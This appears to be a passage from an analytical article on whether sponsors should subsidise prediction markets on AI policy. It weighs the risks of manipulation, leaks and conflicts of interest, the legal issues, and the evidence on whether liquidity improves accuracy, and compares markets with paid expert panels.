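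CRUCIAL, the group behind the trial, is now at Lancaster University. According to the university, the group offered a £20,000 reward fund for forecasts of the 2024 Atlantic hurricane season. The charitable arm of the French reinsurer SCOR is funding the project from 2025 to 2027. *Can expert prediction markets forecast climate-related risks?* (Roulston and Kaivanto, 2024) reports on 24 markets with horizons of 2 to 12 months. Markets have so far run for up to 18 months, according to *A market mechanism for synthesizing predictions of physical climate risks* (Roulston and Kaivanto, 2026).

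CRUCIAL wants to run markets for decades, so it plans to let traders earn interest on their credits while they wait for an answer. Sponsors would pay into a separate trust account, and each credit would be worth the account's balance divided by the number of credits. If the account held £100,000 against 100,000 credits and earned 4% interest, each credit would rise from £1 to £1.04 over the year. Credits would earn this interest whichever market they were in.

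AI policy would be a harder subject. The UK's weather office publishes a new result every month, and the teams could build models from a century of records. A question such as whether Congress will pass an AI law may produce only one result a year to learn from. Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, doubts that markets are the best way to combine expert judgement even on climate.

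Running an invited market is also close to hiring people. *How AI will save prediction markets* raises the question of why a sponsor would subsidise a market when it could pay the informed traders directly, and cites an analysis in which about 3% of Polymarket accounts took more than 30% of all gains. Hanson's answer is that the sponsor doesn't know who the informed traders are. Philippe Trainar, chief executive of the SCOR Foundation, argues that a market draws on many researchers more efficiently than hiring dozens of them at once would. Both answers get weaker once a few rounds have shown who the good forecasters are.

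### Sponsors with something to gain

According to TradeInformer, the most obvious reason to sponsor a market on Polymarket is to help a bet the sponsor already has there. Suppose a trader holds 1,000 "yes" contracts on AI regulation and wants to sell. If the book is thin, so that each 100 contracts sold push the price down a cent from April's bid of 19 cents, the sale raises $145. If a reward of $10 a day leads market makers to bid 22 cents for 1,000 contracts, the sale raises $220. The trader gains $75, minus a day or two of rewards, at the expense of the makers who came for the reward.

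This does readers little harm, because anyone who disagrees with the sponsor can use the extra depth too. The trader behind the 2025 proposal said he or she stood to gain from it, and offered to stay out of the sponsored markets or to put in personal money. Requiring sponsors to disclose their positions would resolve most of this conflict of interest. Struct's listing gives the number of sponsors in each market but not their names.

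Choosing the questions gives a sponsor more influence than holding a position. If an AI company pays for markets on how soon AI will cure diseases, and none on accidents, the prices may be honest but together they will advertise AI. The Sentinel essay warns that forecasts can be used as propaganda, through leading questions or a sympathetic group of forecasters. The choice of forecasters is a risk in any market open only to invited traders. Roulston and colleagues accept that selecting participants is a sensitive issue and want organisers to publish the names of the participating organisations. CRUCIAL also plans a steering group of people who would use the forecasts, to advise on topics, according to the SCOR Foundation's *Climate Risk & Uncertainty Collective Intelligence Laboratory (CRUCIAL)*. A programme funded by AI laboratories would need a similar group that includes people from outside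 the industry.

Research on whether sponsored markets work may have a similar problem, since Polymarket set up an institute in July 2026 to fund academic work on prediction markets (Grigera Naón 2026, *Polymarket launches institute to fund independent academic research on prediction markets*).

### Moving a price that policymakers read

People can gain by distorting a forecast that others act on. The Sentinel essay suggests that funders could promise to release money for an emergency, such as $100 million, once a trusted forecast passes 5%. Anyone who hoped to receive that money would have a reason to buy. If an automated market maker with b at $1,000 priced the event at 3%, pushing the price to 5% would cost $21.

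The usual reply to concerns about manipulation is that manipulators lose money to informed traders, which attracts more informed traders. CRUCIAL's *Climate Risk and Uncertainty Collective Intelligence Aggregation Laboratory* (2022) cites theoretical work in which manipulators make prices more accurate for this reason. It also cites a laboratory study in which manipulators distorted prices, but people who relied on the prices were still better off than without them.

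Whether traders correct a manipulated price depends on the size of the subsidy. An expert who knew that 3% was right would expect to earn about $5 by undoing the $21 purchase, and probably wouldn't bother. With b at $1 million, the same manipulation would cost about $21,000, and the expert would expect to earn about $4,900 by correcting it. When researchers deliberately distorted prices in real markets, the effects faded but were still visible 60 days later, and prices were harder to move in markets with many traders.

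Giving teams equal credits stops a rich manipulator from outspending everyone, but one team can still move a price a long way. With the 2018 trial's settings, a team that spent all 1,000 of its credits on a yes-or-no question could raise the price from 20% to 89%. Other teams would have to notice and trade against it to correct the price. CRUCIAL's white paper suggests that suspicion of manipulation may do more damage than manipulation itself, because officials who think a price is rigged will ignore it even if it isn't. It also argues that markets can only be compared fairly with how experts and governments form their views now, which interested parties with money can influence too.

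Traders can also interfere with the event or with the source that settles the contract. Late in 2025 someone altered a Washington think tank's live map of the war in Ukraine for long enough that Polymarket paid out on Russia's capture of a city it hadn't taken. National employment figures are hard to tamper with, but a contract on whether an AI system has caused a "serious incident" would be much easier to influence because it depends on someone's judgement of what happened.

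### Paying for leaks

In the pitch, Brodey treated leaks as a benefit, arguing that an OpenAI employee with secret knowledge wouldn't join a play-money site to correct a forecast, but might join Polymarket to "make a quick $8,000". One of the pilot's six markets was on the size of GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff already knew. The forum post *When should prediction markets be subsidized?* lists drawing out an organisation's secrets as one use of a subsidy, and notes that this could help or harm society.

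A market with a standing offer to trade lets people profit from secrets without first finding a buyer, even if they have promised an employer confidentiality. A charity that funded a market on a laboratory's unreleased models would be offering money for breach of contract, and might not want to be associated with that.

Fradkin and Karger are considering a ban on trading by employees of frontier AI companies, the ones that build the most advanced models. How much information such a ban would lose depends on the question. These employees probably know little more than other economists or managers about how many bookkeepers will have jobs in five years, so excluding them from that market would lose almost none. They may know more than everyone else combined about whether a model will pass a certain test by June. If a frontier company sponsored a market on that second question and its employees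 couldn't trade, it would be paying outsiders to forecast something it might already know.

A ban would also be hard to enforce on Polymarket's main exchange, where traders use cryptocurrency wallets, but fairly easy in an invited market, because the organiser knows everyone's identity.

### The law

Brodey got around American law by having Sempere place the trades, so only Sempere could fix the bots when they broke. Under a settlement at Ontario's Capital Markets Tribunal (2025), Polymarket's contracts counted as binary options, and offering them to Ontario residents broke the province's securities law. The FBI raided the home of Polymarket's founder in 2024, during an investigation into whether the company was still taking bets from Americans. The Justice Department dropped the case in July 2025 (E&E News' *You can bet on climate disasters*). Fradkin and Karger list a legal ban among the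 ways their project could fail.

Roulston and colleagues believe that prefunded markets avoid most of this. Gambling laws generally cover people who pay to take part, and nobody pays in these markets, so the group describes them as a form of consultancy with payment by results. Manifold similarly reasoned that traders who can only give their winnings away aren't trading for profit in the sense that regulators care about. These are the organisers' own readings of the law. The older Iowa Electronic Markets do take participants' money, but the CFTC has issued a letter tolerating them as an academic exercise with small stakes.

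## Whether better-funded markets forecast better

Sponsors pay for quotes because they want an accurate price. For this to work, the subsidy has to make the market easier to trade in, the easier trading has to attract informed traders, and those traders have to move the price towards the right answer despite other people's trades. The evidence for these stages is uneven, though arguments for subsidies often treat them as one. Subsidies do deepen markets. The evidence that deeper markets attract better-informed traders is mostly indirect, and the evidence that such traders make prices accurate comes almost entirely from busy markets.

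### From subsidy to liquidity

In the clearest case, from February 2026, a Polymarket user called SixCart put about $70,000 of sponsored rewards into the market on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027, apparently by mistake, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Traders Vote on Jesus' Return*. The market already had a narrow spread, but few contracts were available at the quoted prices. Telonex, a company that sells prediction-market data, found that the order book went from thin to thick within minutes. Because the rewards were apparently a mistake, their timing probably had nothing to do with whether market makers were about to arrive anyway, so this is closer to a controlled test than most events on these venues. It is still a single market, and the sum was about ten times what traders had paid for the AI regulation contract from its opening to June.

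The extra depth is very unlikely to have improved the forecast, because market makers came for the reward and nobody has private information about the Second Coming.

Most political markets are much less deep than that. Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, and Elliot Paschal estimated how much money it would take to move the price by 5 cents in each political market on Kalshi and Polymarket. In Free Systems' *Building the truth machine*, Hall reports that he would advise news outlets to quote only 1.3% of the markets, because the rest would take too little money to move. The typical spread was more than 20% of the midpoint, and the AI regulation contract's was 31% in April.

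A sponsor could buy that kind of robustness with an LMSR. For it to cost a trader $10,000 to move the price from 20% to 25%, the sponsor would have to set b at about $155,000, and could lose up to $249,000 if the law passed. Hall would rather the exchanges paid, using part of their earnings from sport. Dalen expects any such money to make trading cheaper and smoother before it improves forecasts.

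### From liquidity to informed trading

Deeper markets reward research better. The same expert could expect to make $16 in April's thin book and $400 in a busy one. In a formal model by the economist Christoph Siemroth, traders with more money to invest have more reason to learn about the outcome, and their trades affect the price more. A few rich traders can then move the price closer to the truth, unless those with the most money started out with worse information.

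A small group of traders seems to account for most of the accuracy of Polymarket's prices. Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo and two colleagues studied $13.76 billion of trading by 1.72 million accounts from 2023 to 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, the researchers report that about 3% of accounts earned profits persistently, and that those accounts' trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes. They found that the other accounts produced most of the volume without making prices more accurate.

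A subsidy that doubled volume could therefore leave the forecast unchanged. Extra uninformed volume might help indirectly by attracting the skilled 3% of accounts, which profit from other people's losses, but a thin AI question has to compete for their attention with the rest of the 98,906 events in the study.

Informed traders who had a choice of venue went to the ones with the most money. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) compared nine betting platforms during the 2024 presidential race, using a standard measure of how much each venue contributes to lasting price changes. Polymarket and Betfair, a British betting exchange, together accounted for nearly 85% of that contribution. Kalshi, which launched its election contracts only that October, had a noticeable share within weeks. But the race was one of the most heavily traded questions these venues have ever had, and the result doesn't show that a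 sponsor who paid for quotes would attract traders to a neglected question.

Accuracy could also affect liquidity. Hall points out that some markets stay illiquid because the price is already right and newcomers have nothing to gain. This would fit Qin and Yang's finding that wider spreads went with more accurate prices. Brahma and colleagues describe liquidity as a chicken-and-egg problem, in which a little attracts more. If they are right, a sponsor might need to pay only at the start, but a market on a bill that doesn't attract gamblers may become illiquid again as soon as the rewards stop.

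### From informed trading to accuracy

A minority of persistent traders apparently set the price on Kalshi in the 2024 election. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) uses anonymised records provided by the exchange. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the lowest returns. Traders with more than 100 trades produced 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to how their home areas voted. Kalshi's prices favoured Donald Trump, who won. Under what economists call the marginal-trader hypothesis, most participants can be biased as long as a few active, unbiased ones have enough money to set the price.

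A market can forecast well with few traders and small stakes. The Iowa Electronic Markets let each person invest at most $500, yet according to Maresca's review of the literature, their election-eve forecasts were off by an average of 1.33 percentage points. Hall cites accurate forecasts from markets with 20 to 60 participants, but a question about AI law may attract fewer than 20.

Informed traders aren't enough to make a market accurate if they hold little of the money. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz showed in 2006 that if traders size their bets to maximise the long-run growth of their money, the price equals the average belief weighted by each trader's budget. If lawyers with $20,000 between them put the chance of an AI law at 10%, and other traders with $80,000 put it at 25%, the price will be 22%.

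Charles Manski argued that same year that the price may be even weaker evidence of what people believe. Suppose every trader has the same budget and bets all of it on whichever side looks underpriced. At a price of 22.5 cents, each "yes" contract is matched with a "no" contract that costs 77.5 cents, so purchases of the two sides are equal when 22.5% of traders buy "yes". Those traders could put the probability of a law anywhere above 22.5%, and the rest could put it anywhere below, so the average belief could be as low as 5% or as high as 40%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that prices stay informative under more reasonable assumptions about risk, and few people bet everything they have. But in a market with a handful of traders, the price depends heavily on which of them have the most money.

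In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) found that larger political trades on Kalshi took place at worse-calibrated prices, the opposite of what one would expect if big orders came from people who knew more. Le compared prices with outcomes across 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, using a slope that is 1 when prices match how often events happen and above 1 when they are too close to 50%. For political contracts on Kalshi, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100. The pattern was not robust on Polymarket, and Le doesn't claim to know the cause.

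### Volume and accuracy across thousands of markets

Most studies skip the middle stage and ask whether busier markets forecast better. Schwarz did this in Asterisk for questions a sponsor might care about. He started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, discarded the categories he considered never useful, and used his company's AI tools to sort the remaining 13,500. That left 6,797 potentially useful markets, of which 5,703 had settled. He scored the settled markets on their prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement.

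Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample, those with higher volume were more accurate. Shorter markets showed no statistically significant relationship between volume and accuracy. Schwarz suggests that popular short markets may be on entertaining subjects that attract less informed traders, and that experts take time to arrive. He also suspects that some markets have high volume only because a few people bet thousands of dollars each. The AI regulation contract had 255 days to run in April, so it belongs to the longer group, where volume seemed to help.

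This is a correlation, and busy markets differ from quiet ones in ways other than volume. Questions that attract money also attract reporters and pollsters, whose work improves the price whether or not anyone subsidises trading. If Schwarz used each market's lifetime volume, some of the trading he counted happened after the price he scored.

The missing relationship in short markets is weak evidence too, because accuracy scores are bad at detecting the errors that matter here. If the right probability is q and the price is p, the expected Brier score is

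q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The left-hand term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The price error is squared, so a 10-point error adds only 0.01. If the true chance of an AI law in April was 10%, a perfect price would have had an expected score of 0.090, and the actual midpoint of 22.5% would have had 0.106. A single outcome is almost no evidence of which price was better.

Schwarz had roughly 4,300 settled markets that lasted less than 90 days, and a study of that size could miss a large benefit from volume. Assume that scores vary between markets with a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a guess. If the busier half's prices were exactly right, the quieter half's would have to be off by about 13 points on average for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about the width of April's whole no-trade band.

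The date of measurement also matters. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found that prices in more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts became more accurate as the close approached. Trading also tends to be heaviest near the close. The last five days of the 2024 campaign produced 63% of Kalshi's election volume. Comparing prices at different stages will therefore show volume and accuracy rising together even if neither affects the other. Schwarz avoids this problem by using fixed dates.

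### Why PredictIt came first in 2024

PredictIt's record in 2024 suggests that high trading costs don't necessarily keep prices wrong. Its fees are among the heaviest of any venue, and that year it capped each trader at $850 a contract. Yet it did best in *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025), which covered more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, against 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

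That result counts against the simple view that the venue with the cheapest trading has the best prices. It is weaker evidence of how much fees distort prices, because the hit rate only records whether a price was on the correct side of 50 cents. PredictIt's withdrawal fee could hold the price of an event with a 90% chance at 84 cents, and both prices would count as hits. The comparison also used prices from election eve, when traders didn't have to tie up money for long, so it leaves out the cost of tying up money for long periods, which matters most for AI questions.

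The venues also listed different kinds of contracts. Kalshi and especially Polymarket had many novelty contracts, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that these were the least accurate. This difference alone could produce gaps this large. Suppose every venue got 95% of its ordinary election contracts right and 60% of its novelty ones. A venue would score 93% if 94% of its contracts were ordinary, 78% if about half were, and 67% if a fifth were.

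When Clinton and Huang adjusted for the type of contract, the difference between Kalshi and Polymarket disappeared, but PredictIt stayed ahead, and markets with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type. Something other than the mix of contracts therefore helped PredictIt, perhaps small stakes that kept out large speculators. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that the researchers suspect herd behaviour. Consistent with that, prices in the national presidential markets often reversed within days, as though traders were overreacting to news and to one another. All of these contracts concerned one election, so a single surprise could make hundreds of them right or wrong together.

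Crane and Strumpf reach a different ranking for the presidential race itself. They scored each forecaster every day with the Brier score, which does reward confidence. The four markets without a cap on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, PredictIt, which has a cap, scored 0.219, and the three leading poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Crane and Strumpf argue that the cap stops people who trade for profit from putting in enough money to set the price.

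However, the race had only one outcome, so the ranking mostly reflects how high a probability each market gave Trump. A forecaster who gave him 59% every day would have scored about 0.17, and one who gave him 53% would have scored about 0.22. In Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, written after the election, Scott Alexander said he had been 90% sure that Metaculus's 50% forecast was right and Polymarket's 60% was wrong. Trump's victory was only 1.2 times as likely under the 60% forecast, so Alexander lowered his confidence to 88%. The result justifies a similarly small update on whether PredictIt or the uncapped markets forecast better.

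Kalshi's contracts on House districts look more like an AI policy market. The exchange opened 24 of them six days before the election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total. Kalshi beat the poll-based models almost everywhere else, but on these contracts it scored 0.241, barely better than a coin flip, while the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have made money.

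FiveThirtyEight published its forecast, so traders needed to do almost no research, and the wait for the result was less than a week. The remaining obstacles to correcting the price were the fee, the spread and the small amount that anyone could win in a market averaging about $10,000. Twenty-four contracts in one election is a small sample, and the markets were new as well as thin. Even so, this is some of the better evidence that a price can stay wrong in a thin market when the correction is free to look up.

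Removing fees wouldn't fix every kind of error. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examined Polymarket purchases up to March 2026. Long shots, defined here as contracts bought below 10 cents, lost 6.3% on average when each market counted equally, and the losses also appeared in markets without reported fees. The losses were no smaller in events where traders could share collateral between competing outcomes, which should have made long shots cheaper to sell. However, long shots gained 4.1% when related markets were first grouped into events, so whether they appear overpriced at all depends partly on this grouping.

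### What experimenters have varied

Nobody appears to have run a field trial that randomly assigned subsidies to questions, on AI or any other topic. Existing experiments vary the market maker's settings, the order of trading or the price.

Blohm, Riedl and colleagues (2012) tested the effect of an LMSR's depth in *The Effects of Prediction Market Design and Price Elasticity on Trading Performance*. They randomly assigned 323 people, mostly students, to six versions of a market, where they traded play money for three weeks on 24 proposals for improving business software. A contract paid if a panel of 11 experts had put its proposal among the five best. The researchers set b, which controls depth, at 219, 548 or 877.

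The setting of b had no direct effect on how well people traded. They traded better when each proposal had its own market, with one contract for success and another for failure, and the benefit was largest at the middle setting. This is mild evidence that b doesn't need to be chosen with great care within a fourfold range. It is weak evidence about subsidies, because the participants had been recruited in advance and the students were earning homework credit, so a deeper market couldn't attract anybody new. The study also measured traders' winnings against expert opinion, not the accuracy of prices against events.

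Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, varied the order of trading under a market scoring rule. Markets in which people traded in a fixed sequence combined information more accurately than markets in which anyone could trade at any time. In the fixed-sequence markets, participants held back when their information was worth more in combination, as two lobbyists might if each knew half of a bill's prospects, but Jian and Sami found no sign of the extra bluffing that theory predicts. People did equally well whether they reported a probability or bought contracts, so a sponsor could let experts report probabilities instead of trading.

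Manipulation experiments are relevant to thin markets because they test whether traders correct a wrong price. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) gives the theory behind the usual reply to concerns about manipulation, that manipulators' losses attract informed traders. In the model, one trader wants to push the price towards a private target. If the other traders are unsure what the target is, they allow for its average value, so that average has no effect on the price. Greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average, because it makes being informed more profitable.

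In this account, a manipulator unintentionally subsidizes informed traders. As with a deliberate subsidy, this improves forecasts only if informed people notice the profit and trade, and in a thin market the profit may be $5. Laboratory results are mixed. In one experiment, manipulators with a single aim and plenty of money destroyed the market's ability to combine information, although the standing bids and asks stayed informative.

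The best field evidence comes from Rasooly and Rozzi's *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). Between December 2023 and April 2024, they picked 817 questions on Manifold, many of them about AI. They randomly raised each question's price by 5 percentage points, lowered it by 5 or left it alone. Manifold uses an automated market maker, so anyone who noticed could trade against the new price at once.

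Only a quarter of the distortion had disappeared after a week, and 31% after a month. In markets still open after 60 days, 41% had disappeared, so a price that started 5 points wrong was still about 3 points wrong. A follow-up using a currency that traders could redeem for dollars gave broadly similar results. The errors may persist partly because traders learn from the price and so mistake a modest error for other traders' information.

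Livelier markets repaired themselves faster. The table shows how much of the distortion disappeared within a week.

| Type of market | Busier or covered elsewhere | Quieter or not covered | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| Total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |
| Same question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |

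Rasooly and Rozzi assigned the price shocks at random, but not the number of traders, so markets with more traders may differ in other ways. They also left out markets with fewer than 10 traders, which probably excludes the kind of question a sponsor would most want to help. Total volume is the weakest predictor in the table and recent trading the strongest, so a sponsor who wants errors corrected might learn more from whether anyone traded yesterday than from total volume.

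A proper trial could combine the two approaches by subsidising a random half of a set of markets, shocking the prices and timing how long they take to recover. Rasooly and Rozzi calculated that 849 markets would give them a 90% chance of detecting a 3-point gap between markets whose prices they had pushed up and those they had pushed down. With the same guess about how much scores vary, measuring accuracy directly would take over 6,000 markets in each group to detect a subsidy that removed a 10-point error from every market, and too few AI questions exist for that. Chen and colleagues propose a smaller comparison for a market on a release date, which would spend a fixed budget when evidence is due to arrive and compare the result with that of a market maker with constant depth.

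### Buying the forecast without a market

A sponsor can also pay forecasters directly, through expert panels such as those of the Forecasting Research Institute or through tournament prizes. The table compares these options with the two ways of funding a market, and gives the price for a question about an AI law where that can be calculated. The examples assume ten hours of work at $100 an hour and a correction in the probability from 20% to 28%.

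| Method | Cost | What the sponsor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of $10 a day for quotes, April to January | $2,550 | A narrower spread, and a correction if somebody comes to trade |
| LMSR with b at $54,500 | About $1,000 expected if it closes after the correction, $33,300 if it stays open, and up to $87,700 at risk | A price that anyone can correct |
| Ten experts at $1,000 each | $10,000 | Ten estimates, with reasons |
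| Invited market with prizes (the 2018 UK climate trial) | £55,000 for six markets, or about £9,200 each | Prices from 28 university teams |
| Tournament (Metaculus on labour automation) | $35,000 in prizes, plus pay for professional forecasters | Forecasts on a set of related questions |

The LMSR is the cheapest option, at $1,000, if it closes at the right moment and a single expert finds the market, is willing to stake $5,740 and is right. Hiring ten people costs more but is much more likely to produce an answer.

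Direct payment also lets a sponsor cover experts' time with a fee and use a scoring rule only to encourage honest answers, whereas a market subsidy has to do both. Suppose an expert gets $1,000 plus $100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Someone who reports a 28% chance that a law will pass receives about $873 if it passes and $967 if it doesn't. Reporting 20% while believing 28% would lower their expected payment by $1.84. That is a weak incentive, but it may be enough for people with no reason to lie. The sponsor still faces Hanson's problem of how to combine the answers.

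It is unknown which method is more accurate on AI questions. Schwarz found too few questions in common to compare the real-money venues with Metaculus or Manifold on any subject. Alexander writes that Metaculus has beaten prediction markets in the past, but Crane and Strumpf cite research showing that Kalshi's markets on inflation and unemployment figures are at least as accurate as Bloomberg's survey of economists. Those figures come out every month and attract many traders, unlike questions about AI law. If AI forecasters are now overtaking the best people, any ranking of human panels may soon be out of date.

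Markets still have the advantage Hanson claimed, that the sponsor doesn't need to know whom to ask. Hall gives the example of an AI expert who notices a remarkable new ability in the model she is using. She isn't on any panel's list, and what she knows hasn't been published, but she can buy a contract that afternoon. A market price can also change at any hour, while a panel answers only when asked. In a thin market this second advantage is mostly theoretical, because the price moves only when somebody trades. Having ten experts each spend an hour on each of eight monthly updates would add $8,000 to the panel's cost, but they would certainly look at the news.

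Panels can also explain their forecasts. Schwarz thinks people want narratives and answers to follow-up questions along with a number, and a price provides only the number. A panel can discuss whether a serious AI incident would make a catastrophe more likely without anyone needing to collect winnings afterwards. But accuracy alone doesn't create an audience. Schwarz says Metaculus's thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over ten years have had minimal effect on institutions.

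Readers can correct some prices for free. Le's slopes imply that political prices on Kalshi sit too close to 50%, so a price of 70 cents a week before the result corresponds to a probability of about 83%. For contracts more than a month from closing, the slope is 1.73, which would turn April's 22.5% for an AI law into about 11%. This correction ignores any general tilt towards "yes" or "no". It also applies a pattern from all of Kalshi's political contracts, including elections, and Le attributes about half of the variation in slopes to noise. Readers can still use it as a first adjustment to a price that nobody has traded on for a day, and it costs much less than $2,550.

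The options may also help one another. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, prices recovered about twice as fast when Metaculus carried the same question, presumably because traders had another estimate to check against. Only 76 or so of the 817 markets had a matching Metaculus question, so the difference could be chance. If it is real, a sponsor who pays a panel and publishes its forecast would also reduce the research that traders need to do on the question.
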